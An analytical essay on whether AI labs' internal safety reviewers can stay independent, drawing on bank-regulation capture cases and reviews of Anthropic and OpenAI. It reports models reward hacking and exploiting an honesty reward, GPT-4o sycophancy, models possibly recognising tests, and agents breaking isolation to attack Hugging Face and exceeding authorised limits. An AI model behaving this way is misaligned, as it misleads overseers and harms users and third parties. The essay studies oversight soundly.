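Those builders would be valuable because they know where models are likely to find shortcuts in training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are sets of tasks that are scored automatically. If a coding task rewards a model whenever a program passes its tests, the model may learn to change the tests instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. An outsider may see only a high score, but someone who has built such tasks would know to check whether the model could edit the test files.

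Knowledge of this kind helped Anthropic in February 2026, during training of its Mythos Preview model. Staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They attributed this to other training environments whose instructions did mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. Linking the notes to the right environments required familiarity with how the company trained the model, though anyone could have spotted the notes themselves. Anthropic did not say whether the people who noticed had built any of the environments, so the case shows the value of a builder's knowledge rather than of rotation itself.

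By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and asked environment owners to test and fix what they had built. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before the company could use it again. The company found problems in over 10% of the environments it was using. Owners were well placed to make repairs, but Anthropic did not specify who did the certifying. The arrangement would meet the old bank standard if the certifier was someone other than the owner.

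The new process also missed faults. Human reviewers dismissed some of the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic did not say who the reviewers were, so it is unclear whether they were defending their own work or simply made mistakes. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and expects to work more closely with owners to make its monitors more precise. Owners can explain why a warning is mistaken, but involving them also creates a risk that they will persuade reviewers to dismiss correct warnings.

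JPMorgan's risk model is a clearer example of an author missing his own error. Patrick Hagan designed and ran the model, so nobody had more chances to notice its calculation mistakes, but the bank's task force found them instead. He was also rushed, so being the author doesn't fully explain why he missed them.

Something similar could happen to the researcher with the refusal method. Suppose she trained the model on direct questions about pathogens and now tests it with direct questions. It refuses 99% of them. She didn't think of splitting a dangerous request into several innocent-looking questions when she designed the method, so she doesn't think to test for it now. If the model refuses only 60% of split requests, and half of the people who would misuse it try that approach, the true refusal rate is about 80%. She would be honest and competent, but her report would be wrong because she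 tested the model only against dangers she had already dealt with.

A builder who has worked on a different model would bring most of the same knowledge without having written the method under review. Such reviewers are easier to find at a lab that trains several models separately. If one flagship model takes up most of the builders' time, nearly everyone qualified to review it may have worked on part of it.

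## Shared beliefs, status and friendship

A reviewer who has never built a model, and has no wish to, can still come to think like the builders. She works in the same offices, reads the same papers and often hears their explanation of a strange result before anyone else's. If she then approves a model she should have held back, she may sincerely believe it is safe enough. Recusal would not prevent this, because she has no conflict of interest to declare.

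### How a reviewer comes to share the builders' views

In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American regulators generally adopted the policies that banks wanted. Kwak (2014), a law professor, doubted in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that self-interest could explain all of this. He argued that regulators more readily accept a position from people in a group they identify with, people of higher status and people they know socially. His example of someone with all three advantages is a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school as the official she is meeting, earns several times as much and has children at the same school as the official's.

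The evidence on group identity comes mainly from experiments in which researchers sort people into groups at random or by a trivial trait. In one that Kwak cites, participants gave more money to members of their own group and were less likely to punish them. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, even though the platoons were formed at random.

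Officials can also identify with the people they check. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to an employee of the institution's regular regulator, thinking the man worked for the bureau. The regulator's employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

A lab reviewer who sees herself as part of a responsible company will probably think it obvious that she should test whether strangers could misuse a model. She may be slower to test whether the company's own executives could misuse it, since that would mean treating her own group as suspects. If a colleague reports that a safeguard works, she may ask for fewer repeat tests than she would if a rival lab reported the same result. And when an outsider complains that the company is judging its own work, she may think the critic is naive about how careful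 her colleagues are.

Status affects judgement even when it is unearned. In one experiment, researchers called some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also cites evidence that people copy those of high status, especially when learning for themselves is hard.

He thought this had helped banks win acceptance for value-at-risk models. Regulators had to choose between an old rule and a new theory. The old rule treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan. Many regulators may not have understood the new theory, but famous economists supported it. An economist's support can be a sensible reason to believe a theory, but accepting the latest theory also brought some prestige.

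Suppose a leading researcher tells a reviewer that a model's attempt to deceive its user was only a quirk of the test. He has been right about such things before, so she should listen to him. But she might drop a follow-up test or accept his argument without data, when she would have done neither if a new recruit had said the same thing. She might also keep a question to herself for fear it will sound basic.

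Friends influence each other partly because they want to be well thought of. Kwak describes a study of supermarket cashiers whose speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind them, who could watch them work. The effect disappeared when their shifts rarely overlapped. A reviewer and a builder may see each other every day for years. The reviewer might leave out a test that would take up the builder's weekend, accept his promise to fix a fault after launch, or decide that her own doubt is too fussy to mention. But the builder may also tell her about a fault he would never put in a report. Kwak accepts that close relationships can help regulators get useful information.

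He expected cultural capture to matter most when checkers resemble the people they check and know them socially, when the industry has high status and an attractive social purpose, and when the issues are technically complex. AI labs meet all these conditions, perhaps more fully than banks did, because the reviewers and builders work for the same company. But most of the experiments involved small sums of money and people with no duty to look for faults. The results make these influences plausible but don't show how large the effects would be in a safety review.

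*Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, identified ten mechanisms of cultural capture and grouped them under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Its definition of cultural capture includes the sidelining of other views. Closeness, identities and networks overlap with Kwak's account. Homogeneity adds the possibility that people with similar training will all overlook the same danger, even if none of them defers to anyone.

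Avoidance means that a checker keeps away from unwelcome information. Mishra (2025), in *Why Cultural Capture Demands a Rethink of Regulatory Basics*, quotes an account of Federal Reserve officials who, before the 2008 crisis, avoided information that contradicted their beliefs about housing bubbles. Mishra, a former official at India's central bank, describes another warning sign that an outsider could look for, which is that regulators start calling the firms they supervise "clients".

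### Deference at the New York Fed

The best evidence from inside a supervisory agency concerns the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which oversees some of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former investment banker, to find out what the New York Fed should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked with eight senior officials and interviewed dozens of employees. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to ProPublica, senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark from his report, and he refused.

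Beim used the word "capture" more carefully. In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), he told a Senate subcommittee that he had found no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. But he had found a great deal of what he called the weak form of capture, in which a regulator fails to enforce rules strictly. Staff deferred to their superiors "similar to an army", and the organisation deferred to the banks. Many people were afraid to speak up.

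Beim blamed this partly on regulators' hopes of a bank job, but also on how much more the banks knew. Around 1980, when he worked at Bankers Trust, the New York Fed asked him to explain swaps, a new kind of contract for exchanging payments. After several hours of explanation, the officials still understood much less than his own staff. He argued that a regulator can demand data but needs a good relationship with bankers to learn what the data mean. A lab reviewer who depends on builders to explain why a test score jumped has the same reason to stay on good terms with them, whether or not she shares their beliefs. A reviewer who has built models herself needs their explanations less.

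In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with rules, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. In January 2012 her team examined a deal that reduced the capital the Spanish bank Santander needed by having Goldman hold shares for it. Michael Silva, who led the team, called the deal "legal but shady" and planned to make Goldman nervous about it. But after the team met with Goldman, another examiner worried that they were pushing too hard and suggested telling the bank not to mistake their inquisitiveness for criticism.

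Segarra also spent nearly seven months examining Goldman's rules on conflicts of interest. She concluded that the bank had no policy that met the Fed's guidance, and specialists who did the same job at other banks agreed. Then a colleague pointed out a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct. Silva urged her to say that the bank had the basics of a policy but had to improve it dramatically. Segarra refused, though she said her superiors could overrule her once she submitted her finding. A week later Silva fired her.

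The New York Fed said it fired Segarra for poor performance, not for raising concerns. Colleagues had complained about her manner, and the recordings contain some evidence that she was blunt. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on its merits. Silva was also willing to criticise Goldman's policy severely, so the final dispute was partly about wording. But two former examiners told ProPublica that the code did not amount to a firm-wide policy under the Fed's guidance, which supports Segarra on the main point.

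Carmen Segarra's recordings are better evidence of deference within the New York Fed than of Goldman's influence over it. Her manager advised her to use the word "definitely" only when there was a consensus, so she had to persuade colleagues as well as produce evidence. The New York Fed's lawyers worried about claiming powers it did not have, which could have restrained Silva even without any contact with bankers. He had also been one of the eight officials who worked with Beim, so he knew about the problem from the start.

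Segarra's personality cannot explain everything, because other examiners made similar complaints. ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* reports that examiners at JPMorgan at the time of the London Whale losses said they were unable to do their jobs, and that some asked for transfers.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

Regulators may have agreed with banks because the banks made good arguments. Before 2007 many economists believed that freer markets would lower the cost of credit, and the crisis that followed doesn't prove that all of them were biased. Kwak thought it would usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture had decided an outcome. He repeated the point in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016): "I completely concede the identification problem."

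Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, writes that social scientists have struggled to identify how capture emerges and lasts. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* instead asks interest groups what they perceive as capture. This measures suspicion of capture, and groups that have just lost an argument may be the most suspicious.

Investigators occasionally express sympathy in writing for the people they investigate. While the SEC was investigating Goldman over a mortgage investment, Reid Muoio, who led the SEC's team on complex mortgage securities, wrote an email about "good people who have done one bad thing". James Kidney, an SEC lawyer who wanted to pursue senior executives, warned colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people who had arranged such deals. Kwak called Muoio's email a smoking gun. But he admitted that the SEC might have lost the broader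 case Kidney wanted to bring, so sympathy may not have changed the decision.

People may also hold the shared view before they meet. A ProMarket article on Jan Broulík's research makes this point about the lawyers and economists who advise companies on competition law. Their main clients are defendants, so the work attracts people who already sympathise with defendants, and others may change their beliefs to feel comfortable in the job. Officials meet these advisers constantly and often leave to join them. Between 2014 and April 2020, 73 people left the competition bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission for jobs that could be traced, and 52 of them went into private practice.

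AI labs probably select for belief in the same way, because someone who thinks nobody should build advanced AI is unlikely to apply. If a reviewer already agreed with the builders when the lab hired her, moving her to another floor won't change her mind. A lab that wants reviewers with different views would need to recruit people who already hold them.

A lab could separate some of these explanations with a blind second review. Suppose a reviewer accepts 36 of the builders' 40 claims about a model's safety. A second reviewer, who sees the same evidence but not the builders' names or the first verdicts, accepts only 30. The difference of six might come from friendship or status, or from the first reviewer knowing which engineers are careful and therefore produce more reliable results. If both reviewers share a mistaken belief about which dangers matter, hiding names will not reveal it. The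 lab would need a third reviewer from outside its usual circle, but she might reject some sound claims because she doesn't understand them.

A different test would check whether a reviewer's standards change after she joins. The lab could give her 20 old cases in her first month, ten of them with faults known to the organisers, and 20 similar cases a year later. Suppose she first rejects nine of the ten flawed cases and five of the ten sound ones. If she still rejects nine flawed cases a year later but only two sound ones, she has become more accurate. If she now rejects six flawed cases and two sound ones, she has become more lenient towards real faults. Comparing her with reviewers who stayed outside the lab would show whether standards had changed across the field.

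No lab appears to have published either test. *Cultural capture among regulators* proposes 33 behavioural indicators for studying the problem, but the list itself is not a finding about any regulator. Kwak noted that experiments can isolate people's motives, but thought them impractical for real regulatory decisions. Such experiments may be easier to run inside a company, which can give two employees the same evidence without changing any law.

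Two studies described earlier come closest to testing whether shared beliefs or friendships make reviewers lenient. SEC lawyers who came from private firms were not systematically more lenient than their colleagues, so a shared background doesn't always produce leniency, but the researchers did not track how each lawyer's standards changed. Patent examiners who stayed in their jobs did not favour firms near their old universities, which is some evidence that old ties alone don't make examiners lenient. However, a firm's distance from an examiner's old university is a crude measure of friendship, and neither study could detect a belief that everyone in the office shared.

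### Beliefs inside the labs

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned in September 2026. He was a builder rather than a reviewer, having worked on Anthropic's pretraining team (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

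That belief could change what a reviewer considers safe enough. Suppose she thinks that delaying a release would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. She also sees a one-in-four chance that a careless rival would take the lead during the delay, which would add 8 percentage points to the risk. The delay would then remove one point of risk but add an expected two (0.25 × 8), so she approves the release. If the rival would add only 2 points, the delay would add an expected half a point, and she should object to the release. Her decision depends on how careless she thinks the rival is, and she has probably learned much of that from her colleagues.

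The belief that one's own lab is the most responsible may be true at one lab, but it can't be true at several competing labs at once. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers in general keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Urgency can have a similar effect. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon told WIRED his colleagues regarded the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". A reviewer who agrees might work harder and take each warning more seriously, but she might also come to feel that there isn't time for a three-week test of an unlikely danger. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had not been at Anthropic long enough for any of his equity to vest. He may therefore not have known how its reviewers handled such choices.

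Nolan describes two further ideas that would make building look more like safety work. Executives at both companies have argued that more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, although they can do more damage when they don't. Both companies also hope that stronger models will help make later ones safe. These ideas may be correct, and the earlier evidence on safety tests shows that some kinds of safety improve with capability. But they are convenient for a company that wants to train a larger model, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company check them.

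There is less direct evidence of deference to leading researchers. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If so, a junior reviewer who copies her seniors may become more worried about AI in general, but she may also copy their decision to keep building it. She can believe that AI could kill everyone and still accept the case for releasing the next model, if she thinks that model will not do it.

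Researchers can share a belief that AI is dangerous without getting it from their lab's culture. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger is more worried than most of them, especially since his estimate covers only a decade, but researchers outside Anthropic share much of his concern.

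### Staff who dissent in public

Shared culture does not silence everyone at AI labs, and some staff have criticized their labs publicly. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. Leike had led alignment research rather than release reviews, but he knew how OpenAI treated safety work. His move to Anthropic shows that he objected to how OpenAI was building AI but was still willing to help a competitor build it.

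Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards work at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning of danger from AI and "a whole series of interconnected crises". NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reports that commentators suspected the company had compromised on safety. But the letter's general language is weak evidence about any particular review.

Coxon was more direct, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He urged other researchers to consider whether to "put your head down" or call for different conditions. He gave up money by leaving two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as self-serving. His case is a reason not to assume that reviewers will always be more cautious than builders.

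Resignations can also leave a lab with less disagreement. If 20 of 100 reviewers have serious doubts and ten of the doubters leave, the share with doubts falls from 20% to about 11%. Dissent from people who stay is therefore more useful evidence about a lab's remaining reviewers than resignations are. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. He and Marks were both still employees, but both lead teams, and a junior reviewer may feel less free to speak. They were also discussing AI in general, which is easier than telling a colleague that his model isn't ready.

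The largest public protest was the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. More than 1,300 employees of leading labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, called for tools that would allow a deliberate slowdown of automated AI development. The number of signatures suggests that lab staff do not all think alike about speed.

A signature on a letter is weaker evidence that the signer agrees with it when their employer has endorsed it. Suppose half of a company's 1,000 employees agree with a letter. If signing might annoy the company, perhaps 150 of those who agree sign it, along with ten who don't, so 94% of the signatures are sincere. If the company endorses the letter, 300 who agree might sign, along with 200 who are only following their managers. That is about three times as many signatures, but only 60% are sincere. These numbers are invented, but they show why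 signatures collected before an endorsement are better evidence of independent thought than those collected afterwards.

The earlier signatures can still have value after an endorsement, because staff may have persuaded the company. Managers and staff may also have reached the same view separately. Nolan reports that by September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

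The letter is about having a way to slow the whole industry, which limits what it can show about reviewers, with or without an endorsement. An employee who thinks her own lab is the careful one has good reason to want this, since it would restrain the rivals she worries about. She could sign the letter and still think her lab should release its next model on time.

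## What internal reviewers at AI labs have found and changed

Judging AI labs' reviewers by actions and outcomes, the standard the 2011 guidance set for bank validators, requires published accounts of who reviewed a model, what they found and what happened next. Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, in reports on the risks of its own models. OpenAI's best-known cases mostly became public because something had gone wrong.

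### Anthropic's pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed whether the company's model Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, such as tampering with safety research. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. They wrote the report as practice for a future obligation under company policy, so no release depended on it, and customers had been using Opus 4 since May.

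Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed drafts of the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the Anthropic team's review. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the internal team fact-checked the whole report and did its own analysis of many of the results. The team was separate from the four people who wrote the report but had the same employer. The report appeared on Anthropic's alignment science blog, so the internal review was largely one group of safety researchers checking another, which is probably easier than confronting model builders.

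METR was more independent of Anthropic. Bowman said it had no financial relationship with the company, but it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and depended on Anthropic for most of its evidence.

Anthropic's internal review team and METR both agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's sabotage risk report but doubted some of the arguments for it. The internal team disagreed with some of the framing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says Anthropic may be overconfident about how well its tests and monitoring would reveal a model with bad aims. METR still thought such aims unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

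METR also gave Anthropic a list of the assumptions behind its assessment and asked the company to confirm each one. Some concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training discourages a model from writing certain things, its reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Anthropic first replied that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that this might not be true.

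Anthropic (2025) attributed the mistake to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only in response to METR's questions. It revised parts of the report and said that working with METR had helped speed up some changes in its practices. It had already moved away from this kind of training pressure in its newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

The Stress-Testing team had access to the same unredacted report, but the misunderstanding came out only when an outsider asked. Perhaps colleagues seldom ask each other to confirm in writing what they all believe. One error is not enough to rank the two reviews, though. Bowman and colleagues wrote that drafting the report and working with both teams had led them to revise their list of threats substantially, but they did not say which team had prompted which change.

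Insiders were also essential to correcting the error, because METR could ask about the training but only Anthropic's staff could find out what had happened. The authors spoke to hundreds of people over about six months. In the process, Bowman said, they came across a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe they studied. An outside reviewer would have had little chance of finding it alone.

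### How much METR's objections changed

An earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new, so at least 11 of the original 23 were no longer there. METR called an issue "significant" if it made a claim meaningfully uncertain without affecting the report's main conclusion.

This is good evidence that Anthropic listened, but it doesn't mean that Opus 4 became safer, because a company can satisfy a critic by explaining its evidence better or claiming less. Anthropic said its edits after the first full draft clarified the existing situation rather than introducing new safeguards. The change in training practice is better evidence of effective challenge, although METR only sped it up.

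METR also had trouble checking what Anthropic told it. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, and the company advertised for volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR could contact them and other employees privately, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account did not differ substantially from the company's. If one in five knowledgeable employees would have contradicted the checklist, one interview would have a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and ten would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

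Anthropic checked the review before publication because of the non-disclosure agreement. METR reported that the company changed nothing. Anthropic published both reviews alongside its own report.

### The staff survey on Opus 4.6

Anthropic then committed to writing similar reports for all models that advance the frontier. In February 2026 it sent METR a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the Stress-Testing team also reviewed that report. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it had two major disagreements about the evidence. METR thought the model might have realised it was being tested in some of the tests of its behaviour, which would make good results less reassuring. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence of what the model was unable to do.

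To judge whether its model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. It reported that none of the 16 participants believed better tools could make this possible within three months. Three had initially said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers to no after Anthropic followed up with them.

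METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on the five people who had said yes. They may have misunderstood the question, and talking to them would be a sensible way to find out. But if Anthropic went back only to those five, the number of yes answers could only fall, even if some of the other 11 had also misunderstood. It would have been fairer to have someone who didn't know the first answers ask all 16 again.

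The survey relied on employees to judge what the model could do. If staff pick up a common view of their models' abilities, 16 of them may make the same mistake. METR recommended more rigorous tests of the model's limits and thought it was still feasible to create them.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February and received a revised report six days later. METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from the review. It kept its criticism of the survey and its complaint that Anthropic had left out a condition from the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. METR (2026) expected the public version to resemble the revised report.

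Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. In one reply, it revealed that an experiment on covert behaviour had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. Such candour helps reviewers, but the public usually sees only that an objection has disappeared and must trust METR's judgment that the private explanation was good enough.

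METR's official review began on 11 February, after the release of Opus 4.6, so it could not have delayed the launch. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That public use is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a lab doesn't have such evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

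### The Risk Reports of 2026

METR was more critical of Anthropic's first company-wide Risk Report, also from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) finds that the section on AI doing its own research and development did not adequately support its conclusion. After months of working with Anthropic, METR had not become more reluctant to criticise it, which is mildly encouraging. METR (2026) again expected changes to the public version.

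Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A company that wanted only flattering reviews would have little reason to do this. But Anthropic did not have to withdraw anything because of the new rating, so it gave up fairly little by making the admission. The rating may also have risen because the models became more capable, rather than because the reviewers became firmer.

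The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but confidence in it fell because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. This makes METR's criticism of the survey more important, because a lab may have to rely more on its staff's judgement when a test can no longer distinguish between models.

The most serious disclosure concerned the classifiers Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. These programs block dangerous exchanges, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk for that period.

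The gap was open throughout both of METR's sabotage reviews. METR could not reasonably have found it, because those reports excluded the risk that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. A reviewer can do excellent work on the questions she is assigned and still miss a simpler failure elsewhere. To find this one, somebody had to list every route by which people could use the model and check that the filters covered each of them, which did not require deep knowledge of how models learn.

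Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing fact that outsiders might never have discovered. But the case is mostly unfavourable evidence about its internal reviewers, because a basic safeguard was missing for eleven months while the company was producing detailed safety reports.

### Doubts about an update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clearer case of reviewers being right but lacking influence. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger or rash plans. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

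OpenAI gave its own account in May. Before a launch, experienced model designers try the new version and look for problems that automated tests might miss. Some of them had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

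These testers were very close to the builders, and arguably were builders themselves. They still noticed that something was wrong, and their experience may have helped. They were overruled because they had only an impression to set against the other side's numbers. An impression is weak evidence, and a company that stopped a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to find out what was bothering them.

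The user trial was also a poor tie-breaker. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model will do well in a trial that measures how much users like it. A trial with more users would have had the same bias, and would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as a possible reason to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good, and would give more weight to hands-on testing. The testers' doubts changed the review process, but only after public complaints had shown they were right. Sycophancy is easy for millions of users to spot within days, but if the testers had been uneasy about a rarer and more dangerous fault, the company might not have learned of its mistake in time.

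### The Hugging Face attack and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before any internal check at OpenAI had traced it to the agents. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published separate reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

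OpenAI's investigators knew its systems best, but they worked for the company with the most to lose from an unflattering explanation. Readers could compare OpenAI's account with reports from the two outside groups, which had less to lose, much as they could compare JPMorgan's account of its trading losses with the Senate subcommittee's interviews. All three reports are accident investigations, so they can help explain what went wrong, but they are poor evidence of whether reviewers inside OpenAI had objected to the test beforehand.

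In September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This appears to be the strongest success of the cases here, because the tests came before the release and the company gave up a major launch.

But the decision came about ten weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. Another model that exceeded its authority could have badly damaged the company, so its leaders had good commercial reasons for caution even without pressure from reviewers. A year earlier, OpenAI might have released a model with the same test results. To give the reviewers credit, an outsider would need to know what they recommended, when, and whether leadership had wanted to go ahead with the release.

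### How much an outcome can prove

Labs sometimes hold back a model for reasons unrelated to a review. Anthropic disclosed in its August report an internal system called Model 2 that it has no plans to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) suggested several plausible reasons, including that the model may be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help others speed up their own AI development. The decision could count as a success for safety reviewers only if the model was held back because it was too dangerous.

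A clean review is ambiguous too, because it may reflect a safe model or a weak reviewer. Suppose 80% of a lab's models are safe enough to release. A strong reviewer approves 90% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones, while a weak reviewer approves 99% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. Approval by the strong reviewer raises the chance that a model is safe from 80% to about 97%, while approval by the weak reviewer raises it only to about 83%.

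An outsider usually doesn't know which kind of reviewer a lab has, but a run of approvals suggests a weak one. The strong reviewer approves 74% of all models and the weak one about 95%. If both kinds were equally likely, five approvals in a row would raise the chance that the reviewer is weak from 50% to about 78%. The true figure would be lower, because this calculation assumes the five models are unrelated, and a lab's successive models tend to resemble each other. A lab that builds safe models will also collect approvals from a strong reviewer.

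For this reason, a review that approves a model and also lists specific faults is more informative than approval alone. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 but also raised objections, and readers can judge whether those are serious. Readers learn much less about a review from a one-line statement that staff tested the model and found it acceptable.

Publication rules also affect which reviews the public sees. Anthropic could veto METR's whole review of the Opus 4.6 report, although METR said this control was mainly for removing sensitive information. Anthropic asked for one small change and approved both versions. METR had also been free to announce that it was doing the review, so people would probably have noticed if nothing had appeared. The several companies studied in METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve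 its publication, but METR warned that it had not designed this pilot to provide robust accountability.

Internal reviewers' objections are much easier to lose from the public record, because people outside the lab often don't know that a review took place. Suppose reviewers at a lab object to 20 releases in a year and leadership accepts five of the objections. The lab describes four of those in its safety reports, and one of the 15 rejected objections reaches the press after an accident. The public would then know of five objections, four of them successful, and might conclude that the lab accepts 80% of objections when it actually accepts 25%.

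Published cases will also understate reviewers' influence if much of their useful criticism is informal. A builder may fix a fault after a reviewer mentions it privately, leaving no formal objection to count. No AI lab's internal reviews have yet received public scrutiny comparable to the Senate's investigation of JPMorgan.

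## Rules and practices that protect reviewers' independence

An outsider who can't tell from a verdict whether a review was strong can at least ask what rules the reviewers worked under. Most safeguards address only one cause of leniency. For example, a researcher who is barred from reviewing her own method may still hope for promotion, and raising her pay wouldn't change her friendships. Many safeguards also take up the time of people who are already scarce.

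### Recusal and cooling-off periods

Recusal is meant to keep researchers from reviewing their own work. The researcher who devised a refusal method would take no part in judging it, and a colleague would design and run the tests. This has little downside if another reviewer understands the method. If nobody does, the lab can use the alternative that bank regulators allowed, in which the researcher does the testing and an independent person criticises it and adds further checks.

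It is harder to decide where a reviewer's own earlier work as a model builder ends. Suppose her colleagues test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and it gives no useful answers. The model may know little biology, or a method she developed may be making it refuse. She has a stake in the second explanation, even though the test is meant to measure the model's knowledge. The lab would also need a record of who designed or managed each part of a model, and it could easily leave out the managers.

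A cooling-off period keeps a new reviewer away from all reviews for a set time, so it also reduces the influence of loyalty to former colleagues. But a year is a long time at an AI lab. A builder who joined Anthropic's reviewers on 1 June 2026 and stood aside for a year would have missed Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by 30 September. At that pace she would miss about 15 models before reviewing one, and much of her knowledge of training would be out of date by then.

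The lab could instead recuse her only from components she had worked on. Suppose the case for releasing each model has ten parts, and her old work affects two of them. She could then review 40 of the 50 parts in those five releases, whereas the full ban would keep her from reviewing any.

A one-year ban is also too short to prevent self-review. If the builders were still using her method in June 2027, she could start reviewing it then. A recusal tied to the method would last as long as the method was in use. The ban is better than recusal only at countering loyalty to former colleagues, and the evidence for that benefit is weak, since SEC lawyers who had come from private firms were generally no more lenient than the others.

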